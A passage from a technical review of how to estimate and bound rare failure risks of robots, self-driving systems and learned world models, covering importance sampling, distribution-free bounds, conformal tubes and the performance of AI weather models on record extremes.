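| Mobile robot | 0.72% | 4,560 | +48% | 17% |
| Racecar | 0.62% | 29,900 | −4% | 7% |
| F-16 | 0.43% | 300,000 | −61.5% | 3% |

The F-16 estimate was less than half the true risk, yet its error varied by only 0.1 percentage points around the average over 20 trials, so consistency across trials did not indicate accuracy. The samples came close to about 59% of real failures, so missed failures probably contributed to the underestimate, and errors in the flow may have as well. The robot's risk was probably overestimated because the ellipsoids that Kruse and colleagues drew around the failure regions also include some safe outcomes.

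These risks are also too large to show the method's advantage. The F-16 flow was trained on a million simulations. About 4,300 of them would be failures, and counting those would estimate the risk to within about 1.5% of its true value. A flow makes more sense when the engineer expects to change the definition of failure many times and cannot rerun the simulator for each one.

For vehicles, researchers more often keep a conventional simulator and change the traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) makes crashes more frequent per mile in simulated traffic while keeping the estimated crash rate unbiased. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies two learned samplers to a commercial self-driving truck system and finds failures where plain simulation found none. These failures are useful for fixing the truck, but estimating their probability also requires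 the importance weights.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to predict which terrain would make a four-legged robot fail. The network chose the terrain, and a physics simulator ran the robot. About 120,000 weighted rollouts gave an estimated failure rate of 3.6 in 10,000 for the original policy and 1.5 in 10,000 for the improved one. A second experiment used 50 weighted trials of a real robot arm placing a banana on a plate. Because the weights were uneven, the effective sample size was only 12.4, and the 95% interval for the original policy's failure rate was 6% to 17%.

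### Missed failure modes

Suppose a robot can drift into a wall on either side, and a violation occurs when a standard normal variable is above 4 or below −4. The true risk is 0.0000633. An engineer who knows only about the right-hand wall draws 450 samples from the proposal with mean 4. The resulting estimate is about 0.0000317, half the true risk. Its standard error is only 10% of the estimate, so the true risk is ten standard errors away.

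The estimator is still unbiased, because the proposal can produce values below −4. It does so about once in $10^{15}$ draws, and each of these draws has a weight of more than 20 billion. They make the true variance so large that reducing the error to 10% would take about $10^{17}$ samples. But the standard error the engineer computes stays small, because none of the engineer's samples fell below −4.

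Delecki and colleagues observed this on their pendulum, which can fall left or right. They compared their method with the cross-entropy method, which draws samples, keeps those closest to failure, fits a new proposal to them and repeats. The version they tested used the same disturbance distribution in every state, and it learned to push the pendulum only one way. Its estimates were 54% too low on average and varied by only 5%. The state-dependent proposal was also Gaussian at each step, but it could push the pendulum in whichever direction it was leaning, so it covered falls in both directions.

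The cross-entropy method repeats the approximation that caused the original problem when its proposal is a single Gaussian. If the near-failures lie in two groups, the fitted Gaussian either covers both and wastes samples on the safe region between them, or shrinks onto one group and misses the other.

Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how much a Gaussian proposal can miss. They simulated a car with noisy sensors crossing an intersection while another car approached from one of four directions. In the case where collisions were rarest, 707 million plain simulations produced 1,028 collisions, or about 1.5 per million. The cross-entropy method with a Gaussian proposal found none. A diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into samples from a distribution of almost any shape, produced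 collisions in 21% of its attempts, and its samples covered 80% of the known collisions.

In the other three cases, the Gaussian covered 24% to 48% of the known collisions and the diffusion model covered 43% to 90%. More flexible proposals therefore help but can still miss more than half of the failures. Wang and colleagues did not estimate probabilities, and they could measure coverage only because they had run the plain simulations.

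A mixture handles the two-wall example if the engineer knows about both walls. Drawing half the samples around 4 and half around −4 gives the correct risk with a 10% error from the same 450 draws. If one wall is unknown, including the original distribution in the mixture, as Schmerling and Pavone did, offers limited protection. If 10% of the samples come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10, which rules out the weights of 20 billion. But there is then only a 0.3% chance that any of 1,000 samples hits the unknown wall. If a sample does hit it, the estimate jumps to about 1%, roughly 160 times too high, and the engineer can at least see that something is missing.

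Splitting can lose a failure mode in its first stage. If most rollouts that come near the wall drift there, the selection keeps those, and later stages explore only their descendants. The selection drops a rollout that would have reached the wall through a rare slip unless it was already among the closest. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026), which addresses systems with several failure modes, cites published counterexamples to subset simulation.

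A learned proposal can also undersample the same failures that the system under test handles badly. He et al. use one risk network to choose scenarios for both training and evaluation, and to decide when the specialist policy takes over. If the network gives a type of fall a low score, the robot gets little practice at avoiding it and the evaluation rarely tests it. They note that their confidence intervals for the real arm do not account for uncertainty in the network.

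*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a model of human driving, instead of the automated vehicle, to decide which traffic manoeuvres are dangerous. The proposal distribution therefore does not depend on the vehicle under test. However, if a manoeuvre causes problems only for the automated vehicle, the method will treat it as harmless and will not sample it more often.

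## Bounds that hold without the Gaussian assumption

A risk estimate can look precise and still miss a failure mode. A proven upper bound on the risk prevents this as long as its proof's assumptions hold, but it usually requires a much larger safety margin or much more computation. The proofs differ mainly in what they assume: correct moments, a correct Gaussian process, a known limit on how complicated the dynamics are, or test runs that resemble the planned one.

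### What the mean and variance can guarantee

Suppose an engineer knows the true mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a quantity $X$ and nothing else about its distribution. *Cantelli's inequality* limits the probability that $X$ lies at least $k$ standard deviations above its mean:

$$\Pr(X\ge\mu+k\sigma)\le\frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 3.09 standard deviations with probability 0.001, but the inequality allows a probability of up to 0.095. The table compares the margins, in standard deviations, that guarantee the risk stays within a given level.

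| Allowed violation | Normal margin | Worst-case risk at the normal margin | Margin for any distribution | Margin for any single-peaked distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 27% | 4.36 | 2.81 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 16% | 9.95 | 6.59 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 9.5% | 31.6 | 21.1 |
| 0.0001% | 4.75 | 4.2% | 1,000 | 667 |

The warehouse robot's position has a standard deviation of 10 cm, so guaranteeing a risk of at most 0.1% without the Gaussian assumption requires a margin of 3.2 metres instead of 31 cm.

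No tighter bound is possible without more information, because one distribution reaches this one exactly. That distribution is a rare fork, with a probability of $1/(1+k^2)$ at $k$ standard deviations above the mean and the rest slightly below the mean. The bound is therefore much closer to the true risk for forks than for smooth tails. In the wheel-slip example with a limit of 8 cm, the bound is 3.1% and the true risk is 0.98%.

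A constraint that must hold for a whole family of distributions is called *distributionally robust*. *Stability for Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2014) uses the result that a chance constraint holds for every distribution with a given mean and covariance exactly when

$$h^\top\bar x_t+\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}\,\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma_t h}\le b .$$

This is the normal-quantile constraint with a larger multiplier, so it is just as easy to optimize. But it becomes far more conservative when the risk limit applies to a whole path. Dividing a 0.1% risk equally among 50 steps raises the normal multiplier from 3.09 to 4.11 and this one from 31.6 to 224.

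If the distribution has a single peak, the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality lowers the bound to $4/(9(1+k^2))$ for $k$ above about 1.3. At small risks this cuts the margin by about a third. The lower bound can fail when the outcomes split into two groups. For example, the wheel might slip in 1% of runs, with the two groups centred 10 cm apart and a standard deviation of 0.1 cm in each. If the limit is 9.5 cm from the centre of the main group, in the direction of the slipped runs, the true risk is 1%. Cantelli's inequality gives a bound of 1.1%, but the single-peak formula gives 0.5%, which is below the true risk.

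Higher moments can reduce the margin more. Markov's inequality applied to the fourth power of the deviation gives

$$\Pr(X\ge\mu+k\sigma)\le\frac{\mathbb E[(X-\mu)^4]}{k^4\sigma^4}.$$

If the fourth moment equals that of a normal distribution, a margin of 7.4 standard deviations guarantees at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding it. If the sixth moment is also normal, 5.0 standard deviations are enough. But these moments are hard to estimate. In the original wheel-slip example, the 1% of runs with a slip contribute 97% of the fourth moment, so the tail would look almost normal in a sample without slips. With the correct fourth moment, the bound at 8 cm is 2.7%, hardly better than Cantelli's 3.1%.

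### When the moments are wrong

Cantelli's inequality holds for a distribution of any shape, but it requires the true mean and variance. Linearization does not give these, and chained moment matching gives them only for the first step from a Gaussian start. In the stable-region example of Polymenakos and colleagues, moment matching gives a standard deviation of 0.0008 after two steps. With that value, the two-sided version of the inequality puts the risk below one in a million, but the true risk is 1 in 600.

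Redrawing model errors at every step also invalidates the bound. In the unknown-offset example, it gives a long-run standard deviation of 3.58 instead of 10.5. Applying Cantelli's multiplier of 4.36 for a 5% risk would then set the limit at 15.6, which the state would exceed with probability 6.9%, even though the real distribution is Gaussian.

Some methods allow for errors in the moments. *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control Based on Sample Statistics* (2023) derives a version of the inequality for a mean and variance computed from samples. It approaches the original as the sample grows and adds little caution in the paper's demonstration. Sun, Cescon and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets*, instead assume that the true moments lie within a stated distance $\rho$ of the nominal ones. For one variable this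 distance is

$$\sqrt{(\mu-\hat\mu)^2+(\sigma-\hat\sigma)^2},$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the nominal values. The required margin is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}\;\hat\sigma+\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}} .$$

At an allowed risk of 0.1%, every centimetre of possible error in the moments adds 31.6 cm to the margin. The possible error also accumulates over time. If a system keeps 95% of a deviation from one step to the next, a 1 mm error in the moments of each disturbance can grow to a 2 cm error in the moments of the state, which adds 63 cm to the margin.

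Sun and colleagues tested their controller on a simplified drone flying into the corner between a wall and the floor while a steady wind pushed it toward both. Their controller never exceeded the risk limit, while one that treated the nominal moments as exact did in some cases. The proof covers linear systems whose disturbances are independent over time, so it does not apply to a nonlinear learned model or to an unknown offset that stays fixed throughout a run.

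### Intervals around a Gaussian process rollout

Polymenakos and colleagues avoid moments altogether. They start from any single predicted path $\hat x_0,\hat x_1,\ldots$ and surround each point with a region that most trajectories of the Gaussian process cannot leave. Let $e_t$ be the distance between the random state and $\hat x_t$, and let $K_t$ be the size of the region at step $t$. Their theorem states that

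$$\Pr(e_{t+1}>K_{t+1})\le q_t\,\Pr(e_t\le K_t)+\Pr(e_t>K_t),$$

$$q_t=\Pr\Big(\sup_{|x-\hat x_t|\le K_t}|f(x,u_t)-\hat x_{t+1}|>K_{t+1}\Big).$$

Here $f$ is the unknown function and $u_t$ is the action. A trajectory can be outside the next region because it had already left the current one or because the function sends some point of the current region too far. If 1% of trajectories have already left and $q_t$ is 2%, the bound for the next step is 2.98%. The method makes each $K_{t+1}$ as small as the tolerance allows and repeats the calculation.

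The supremum is needed because the state could be anywhere in the region. A function that is very unlikely to be extreme at any one point can still be extreme somewhere. For $n$ state components, the researchers bound this probability by

$$q_t\le 2\sum_{i=1}^n\exp\!\left(-\frac{\eta_i^2}{2\xi_i}\right).$$

In this formula, $\xi_i$ is the largest variance of component $i$ anywhere in the region. $\eta_i$ is the margin left in the next region after subtracting how far the mean prediction can stray from $\hat x_{t+1}$ and how much the random function can vary across the region. Because of the exponential, reducing $q_t$ to 0.1% with one component takes a remaining margin of 3.9 standard deviations, compared with 31.6 for Cantelli's inequality. Most of the bound's conservatism comes from the two subtracted terms and from using the worst point of the region at every step.

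In a test on the mountain car, the researchers trained the Gaussian process on 500 random actions and computed 90% bounds for a sequence of five actions. The bounds grew from 0.02 to 0.225 for position and from 0.02 to 0.595 for velocity. Of 1,000 simulated trajectories, 91.6% stayed within the bounds, which is less than two standard errors above 90%. In six further tests, on controlled and uncontrolled systems with one to three state variables, between 3.5% and 9.6% of transitions broke bounds meant to allow at most 10%. These results support the method at a risk of 10%, but they are too coarse to test a risk of 0.1%.

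The guarantee assumes that the Gaussian process is correct, including its kernel settings, and the published version applies to each time step separately. The proof also treats time steps as independent when it replaces the probability of a large movement, given that the state lies in the region, with the unconditional probability $q_t$. This replacement is valid only if the state is independent of the function that produced it.

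Adding the probabilities avoids this problem. If a trajectory starts inside the first region and no supremum is too large, it stays inside every region. Boole's inequality then gives

$$\Pr(\text{leaving any region by step }T)\le\Pr(e_0>K_0)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}q_t,$$

with no assumption about independence between steps. For five steps at 2% each, the total is 10% instead of the recursion's 9.6%. The sum also bounds path risk, provided that all the regions avoid the forbidden states.

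The bounds are slow to compute in high dimensions. The method finds the largest mean and variance in a region by repeatedly dividing the region into smaller pieces, which in the worst case takes time exponential in the number of state variables. The regions must also widen as the horizon grows, because one tolerance is divided among more steps.

### Planning for every plausible function

Another approach treats the dynamics as fixed but unknown and plans for every function that the data leave plausible. Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, combine a known physical model with a Gaussian process for an unknown force $g$. They use a theorem which states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

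$$|g(x)-\mu(x)|\le\beta\,s(x)\quad\text{for every }x,\qquad \beta=B+\frac{R}{\sigma}\sqrt{D+2\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

The functions $\mu$ and $s$ are the Gaussian process's mean and standard deviation. $B$ is a known upper limit on the function's *norm*, a measure of its size and roughness that depends on the kernel. $R$ describes the noise in the data, $\sigma$ is a setting of the regression, and $D$ depends on the recorded inputs. Because the inequality holds at every state at once, it holds along the whole trajectory, even if errors persist between steps. The failure probability $\delta$ enters $\beta$ through a logarithm, so with $R=\sigma$, reducing $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% raises $\beta$ by at most 1.3.

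The controller surrounds its planned path with a tube that contains every possible trajectory. It needs a feedback law that pulls neighbouring trajectories together at some rate $\rho$, measured with a suitable distance function. The size $d$ of the tube then follows

$$\dot d=-(\rho-L)\,d+G\,\beta\,s(z)+E,$$

where $z$ is the planned state, $L$ limits how quickly the unknown force changes with the state, $G$ converts force errors into the chosen distance, and $E$ covers the largest disturbance. If $\rho$ exceeds $L$, the tube stays bounded however long the horizon. Otherwise it grows exponentially.

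From a feasible start, the system is guaranteed to satisfy all its constraints at all future times with probability at least $1-\delta$. This guarantee requires bounded disturbances, a valid $B$, known limits on the force's slope, and a feedback law that contracts fast enough, which may not exist for some systems. Gaussian process noise is unbounded, so an engineer would have to truncate it and add the probability of exceeding the cutoff to the risk.

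Dubied and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone with six state variables, flying over a hill where an unknown ground effect pushes it upward. An older method, which propagates ellipsoids through a linearized model, diverged numerically after about one second of prediction. The new tube stayed bounded over the 7.5-second horizon. Updating the model with data from the flight brought the drone to its target region 6% faster.

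The demonstration does not establish a particular value of $\delta$, however, because the researchers set $\beta$ to 3.0 instead of calculating it and took the slope limits from the true function, which a real engineer would not have. Scampicchio and colleagues note that such bounds depend on quantities that are usually unknown, and that users typically choose the multiplier by rule of thumb. The resulting margin is often sensible, but it has no stated failure probability.

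Each optimizer iteration took 51 milliseconds, or 89 with model updates. The controller replans every 150 milliseconds and allows up to 50 iterations, so it could run in real time on that laptop only if one or two were enough. The method also doesn't estimate how often a rejected plan would fail, so a plan whose tube touches an obstacle may be dangerous or may be safe under all but a few extreme functions.

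### Mixtures with a certified error

A mixture of many Gaussians can keep the shape that a single Gaussian loses, and some methods also calculate how far the mixture can be from the true distribution. *Uncertainty Propagation in Stochastic Systems via Mixture Models with Error Quantification* (Figueiredo, Patane and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the mixture puts 1% of its probability in the forbidden region and the distance is certified to be at most 2%, the step risk is at most 3%.

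The method divides the state space into cells and moves all the probability in each cell to one representative point. Passing these points through the dynamics and adding process noise produces the next mixture, much as in the quadrature method of Vinogradska and colleagues. Each step adds an error of at most

$$\sum_k \hat p_k\,\max_{x\in\text{cell }k}\mathrm{TV}\big(p(\cdot\mid x),\,p(\cdot\mid x_k)\big),$$

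where $\hat p_k$ is the probability in cell $k$, $x_k$ is its representative point, and TV is the distance between the two next-state distributions. An algorithm then divides the cells that contribute most.

In one test, a system's possible starting states form two separate groups, and its trajectories pass a forbidden region. When most trajectories crossed the region, the simulated step risk was 38.0% and the certified bound was 42.1%. By the tenth step, none of the 10,000 simulated trajectories was in the region, but the bound was still 6.2% because nearly all of it came from accumulated error. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Total Variation Distance* (2022) notes that no plan can satisfy the constraint if the total variation distance exceeds the allowed risk.

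Reducing the error takes many more Gaussians. For one step of a system with two state variables and a noise variance of 0.01, 115 Gaussians gave an error of 20.5%, and 112,994 gave 0.7%. Halving the error took about four times as many Gaussians, so reaching 0.1% would take more than five million. The computing time grows with the square of the number of Gaussians. For a three-variable model of a car, the certified error rose from 2.8% after one step to 19.8% after five.

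More recent methods use the *Wasserstein distance*, roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti (2025), in *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise*, allow the starting and noise distributions to be uncertain too. They prove that the distance converges to a finite value when the dynamics pull trajectories together, and their examples include neural-network dynamics. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (2025) tests a related method on a nonlinear system with ten state variables.

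A small Wasserstein distance is weaker evidence about risk than a small total variation distance. Two distributions concentrated a millimetre apart are close in the Wasserstein sense, but if the limit runs between them, one has no risk and the other is certain to violate it. Process noise smooths out such jumps, and Prattis and colleagues use this to obtain a bound for flat limits. With one state variable, a certified distance $w$ and a noise standard deviation $\sigma_w$, it is

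$$\big(\text{error in the step risk}\big)^2\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{w}{\sigma_w}.$$

The certified distance must shrink with the square of the allowed error, which makes small risks hard to bound. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, limiting the error to 1% requires a certified distance of about 1.3 micrometres, and limiting it to 0.1% requires about 13 nanometres.

Prattis and colleagues used three points per step, and in the obstacle task with two-sided noise each control step took 249 milliseconds on average, compared with 7 milliseconds for a single Gaussian. The guarantee may need more than three points. These certificates also assume that the learned dynamics are exact and that the noise is independent between steps. They suit a network with one fixed set of weights and additive noise. Treating a Gaussian process's model uncertainty as part of that noise would bring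 back the error of redrawing that uncertainty at every step.

### Conformal regions for whole trajectories

*Conformal prediction* sets the size of a safety margin from errors observed in real or simulated test runs. It needs no assumption about the shape of the errors and does not require the model to be correct. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, apply it to a parking controller that predicts a vehicle's motion from camera images. For each of $N$ test runs that played no part in training, they compare the predicted trajectory with the one that occurred and record a single score:

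$$R=\max_{t,i}\frac{|\text{prediction error of component }i\text{ at step }t|}{\text{typical size of that error}} .$$

To cover a new run with probability $1-\alpha$, they sort the scores and take the one with rank $(N+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. They multiply that score by the typical error at each step to get the width of a tube around the predicted path. Since the score records the worst error over all steps, the tube contains the entire trajectory with probability at least $1-\alpha$, however the errors at different steps depend on each other.

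Using one score per run also takes less data than calibrating each step separately and adding the failure probabilities. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes that simpler method but uses a whole-trajectory score because it gives tighter regions. With one score per run, bounding the risk at 0.1% takes at least 999 test runs, since with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of scores and the tube is infinitely wide. Dividing the 0.1% equally among 50 steps would raise the minimum to 49,999 runs.

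With 999 runs, the tube is as wide as the worst error among them. The 0.1% guarantee is an average over all the test sets the engineer might have collected. For 37% of such sets, the actual probability of leaving the tube is above 0.1%, and for 5% it is above 0.3%. To be 95% confident that a particular tube meets the 0.1% bound, the engineer needs about 3,000 runs, the same number as for a direct count with no violations.

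The guarantee also averages over situations. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) gives a guarantee for a new planning problem drawn from the same distribution as the test problems. These problems may differ in their obstacles, starting states and goals, so a 95% success rate could mean 100% on the easiest 90% of problems and 50% on the rest.

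All of this requires the new run and the test runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Planning can break this condition because a planner compares many candidate trajectories and picks those that look best, which may be the ones where the model is too optimistic. Kim and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover all candidates simultaneously, and that the selected plan must itself satisfy exchangeability. If each candidate has a 10% chance of leaving its tube, about 100 of 1,000 would do so, and the planner could easily pick one of them.

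Their guarantee also holds only at the end of each short block of actions, when the plan is carried out without replanning, and it assumes that the controller estimates the obstacles' positions conservatively. In 288 simulated parking trials with replanning, the controller violated no constraints. For tractor-trailers, a version without the safety check violated them in 34.4% of trials. However, 288 trials without a violation show only that the average risk is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

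## What risk estimates from neural world models can and cannot show

A *world model* is a neural-network dynamics model that often predicts camera images or a compressed internal state instead of a short list of positions and speeds. The proven bounds in the previous section are mostly hard to compute for networks this large, so engineers usually run many rollouts and count the failures. World models rarely force the predicted distribution into a single Gaussian, which removes the main cause of propagation error. Model error is the larger concern, because a network can produce realistic rollouts and still get the frequency of rare events badly wrong.

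### What a rollout draws at random

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups world models partly by what they predict, such as images, rewards or the space that objects will occupy. Sorting them by what a rollout draws at random is more useful for estimating risk. In the table, a *latent state* is the compressed internal summary that some models use in place of the physical state.

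| Type of model | Example | Random draw | How a rare event can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | GraphCast, a weather model | None | The model predicts one outcome, often close to the average |
| Gaussian latent state | PlaNet, which plans from camera images | A vector of Gaussian numbers at each step | The latent state omits the hazard, or the program uses the mean instead of a draw |
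| Discrete latent state | DreamerV3, which learns policies from simulated experience | A category for each of several variables at each step | The program picks the likeliest category, or separate draws break up a rare combination |
| Diffusion or other generative model | Veo, a video generator | Noise that a network turns into the next images | Sampling settings reduce variety, or a common outcome replaces a rare one |

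If a deterministic model is run ten thousand times from the same starting state with the same actions, every rollout is identical, so the estimated risk is either 0 or 100%. Varying the starting state adds some spread but leaves out process noise. A network that minimizes squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. In the earlier example where a wheel slips in 1% of runs and throws the robot 10 cm sideways, such a network would predict a sideways error of 0.1 cm every time.

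In a model with a Gaussian latent state, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation at each step. The program draws a latent state from that Gaussian and feeds it into the next step. Suppose one latent number measures how slick the floor is and has a standard normal distribution, and the network has learned to predict a slip when that number exceeds 2.33. The next position is then Gaussian around 10 cm in 1% of the rollouts and around 0 cm in the rest. Each prediction is Gaussian, but the rollouts form two groups, and the estimated risk of passing a limit at 8 cm is 0.98%, which is correct. Moment matching gave about 1 in 100 million for the same slip because it merged the two groups into one Gaussian. A latent-state model has this problem only if the program also refits a Gaussian to the rollouts, as Deep PILCO did.

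A latent state can omit a hazard before any sampling starts. According to the survey, information irrelevant to reward may still matter for safety. If the network learned to discard a wet patch on the floor because it rarely affected the reward, the rollouts cannot show a higher risk of slipping there.

A discrete latent state can represent a fork in a single draw, because one category can stand for a slip and another for normal rolling. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, give the equations for a model of this type, which they use to monitor software agents:

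$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad z_t\sim p(z_t\mid h_t).$$

Here $h_t$ summarizes the history up to step $t$, $f$ is a recurrent network, $a_{t-1}$ is the previous action and $z_t$ is the random latent state. The latent state consists of several categorical variables, which the program draws independently given $h_t$. Suppose a slip has a probability of 1% and always changes two of these variables together. Independent draws change both only 0.01% of the time, and about 2% of the time they change one without the other, which never happens in reality. The network can avoid this by storing the slip in a single variable, but it doesn't have to.

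A diffusion model produces an image or video clip by starting with random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, describes a system that uses this method to predict the views from four robot cameras, given the current images and a planned sequence of arm poses.

The random draws in all the sampled models represent process noise, not model uncertainty, because the network's weights stay the same in every rollout. Schoellig and colleagues note that neural-network dynamics models usually learn a single estimate of the weights. Without something like an ensemble, 10,000 rollouts therefore test only one version of the dynamics.

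### How training and sampling thin out the tail

A network learns how often something happens mainly from examples. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 episodes, a data set of 5,000 episodes has a 61% chance of containing none. Learning a 0.1% risk to within 10% from examples alone would take about 100,000 recorded episodes, the same as the number of rollouts needed to estimate that risk by counting failures. A world model can do better only by generalizing, for example by learning from ordinary driving how friction affects grip and applying this to a wet floor. This may work, but confirming it requires data from wet floors.

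The training loss also gives the network little reason to get a small probability right. Suppose the true probability of a failure is 0.1% and the model gives 0.01%. Under the standard log-likelihood loss, this tenfold error raises the average loss by

$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.0001}+0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.9999}\approx0.0014 .$$

Overstating the standard deviation of a single Gaussian output by 4% raises the loss slightly more. A model that predicts thousands of pixels can reduce its loss in many ways that do not improve the risk estimate.

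Some latent-state models are trained with a loss that does not penalize small errors. Lin and colleagues, for example, compare the latent distribution predicted in advance with the one inferred after the next observation, and differences below a fixed threshold add no penalty. With a threshold of 1, a model that predicts a 30% chance of a slip on a step where none occurs incurs no extra penalty if the rest of the prediction is accurate, because the difference is only $-\ln0.7=0.36$. Small probabilities can therefore end up too high as well as too low.

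Sampling settings can then remove rare events that the network learned. Lowering the *temperature* from 1 to 0.8 makes likely outcomes more likely and reduces a 1% category to 0.32%. Sampling only from the most likely categories, up to a total probability of 95%, removes it completely. Many diffusion models use *guidance*, which makes samples match the given conditions more closely but usually makes them less varied. Suppose an outcome has a standard deviation of 1 given the robot's action and 2 without that information, with the same mean in both cases. At a guidance strength of 2, the target distribution under the standard formula has a standard deviation of 0.76, and the probability of passing a limit 3.09 units from the mean falls from 0.1% to 0.002%. These settings can make videos look better, so an engineer who tunes them by eye may reduce the estimated risk without noticing.

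Long rollouts add further error because each predicted image becomes part of the input for the next. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared simulated robot episodes with real ones, using 324,000 short segments chained into episodes of roughly 20 to 30 segments each. They found that following the robot's actions accurately over a long rollout mattered more for judging policies than short-term visual realism. If each segment independently has a 1% chance of an error that changes the outcome, about 22% of 25-segment episodes contain at least one such error. A true failure risk of 0.1% would be hard to detect among so many errors.

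As with smaller models, using more particles does not correct these errors. If the real risk is 0.1% but the risk under the world model is 0.02%, a million rollouts will give an estimate close to 0.02%.

Wang and colleagues report in their survey that uncertainty estimates in learned dynamics models can be inaccurate enough to impair planning, and that the evidence they reviewed does not establish calibration on rare hazards. That evidence therefore does not show whether hazards that a model predicts with a probability of 0.1% occur about 0.1% of the time. Studies of training coverage also do not show that a particular data set covers rare hazards, or how often accidents would happen in operation. The survey cites 163 works and covers research available up to September 2026, but it is a structured selection, not a complete census, so it may have missed a relevant experiment.

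### Learned weather models on record-breaking extremes

Weather forecasting is outside the survey's scope because its models do not predict the effects of actions, but it allows a far larger test of rare events than robotics does. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three deterministic AI models on the year 2020. They defined a heat record as the highest temperature for each land grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. In 2020, 162,751 readings exceeded these records. That is about 1 in 1,100 of the readings tested, close to the 0.1% risks in earlier examples.

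The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated record-breaking temperatures. HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, did better at almost all lead times. The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues interpreted this as a structural difficulty with predicting beyond the training data.

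An ideal deterministic forecast would show part of the same pattern. Suppose each day's temperature differs from normal by a predictable amount with a standard deviation of 3 °C, plus an unpredictable amount with a standard deviation of 1 °C, both Gaussian. The forecast with the smallest squared error is the predictable part. It averages 4.5 °C above normal on days that turn out 5 °C above normal, and 9 °C above normal on days that turn out 10 °C above. The shortfall grows with the extreme even though nothing caps the forecast. The forecast also undercounts extremes. If the real temperature exceeds a threshold on 0.1% of days, the forecast exceeds it on only 0.056%. A deterministic world model that had learned the average outcome perfectly would undercount constraint violations for the same reason.

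Selecting days by their outcome also penalizes a physics simulation, so this selection does not fully explain why HRES did better. The comparison also depends on the reference data. Zhang and colleagues mainly followed the usual practice of scoring the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own initial analysis. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a coarser grid with the same reference for every model. On temperature records two days ahead, the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5, and HRES had smaller errors against its own analysis. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors against either reference. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) instead recalibrated all the forecasts in the same way and found that the AI models were potentially more accurate on record-breaking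 events overall.

Zhang and colleagues expected AI models that predict a full distribution to have similar trouble with records. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that two such models did well. One was WeatherGen, the operational version of the diffusion model GenCast, and the other was WeatherNext 2, which turns random perturbations into forecasts. The researchers tested both on heat records over land in 2022, and compared them with an *ensemble* of 50 physics simulations and with a version of that ensemble corrected by fitting a Gaussian to past errors in each grid cell.

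| Forecast | Records predicted per record observed, three days ahead | Observed records above every ensemble member |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 1.03 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 1.04–1.06 | 11–21% |
| Physics ensemble | 0.68 | 39–45% |
| Physics ensemble, Gaussian correction | 1.39 | 9–16% |

The AI ensembles predicted close to the right number of records, so a learned model with enough data can get the overall frequency of rare events about right. The Gaussian correction helped the physics ensemble cover more of the records but made it predict 39% too many. Wessel and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian's tail is too heavy for record temperatures, which would be another case of the Gaussian shape overstating a risk. The AI ensembles again beat the physics ensemble when the forecasts were checked against 5,778 weather stations, but about half of the station records were still higher than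 every AI ensemble member's forecast.

Results for more extreme records are less reassuring. Van Velthoven and colleagues raised the threshold to two standard deviations above the old record, using the standard deviation of the monthly maximum across years. In forecasts two days ahead, four AI ensembles scored 55% to 62% better than the physics ensemble on a measure that penalizes both missed records and false alarms. Yet two of the AI models predicted 2.2 and 2.5 times as many of these extremes as occurred, and the other two predicted 0.64 and 0.68 times as many. The physics ensemble predicted 8.3 times as many. Only 28 readings exceeded the threshold, and some may belong to the same heatwave, so these ratios are rough. WeatherNext 2's entire advantage at this threshold came from smaller penalties on readings that did not exceed it. On the 28 that did, its forecasts were 18% worse than the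 physics ensemble's.

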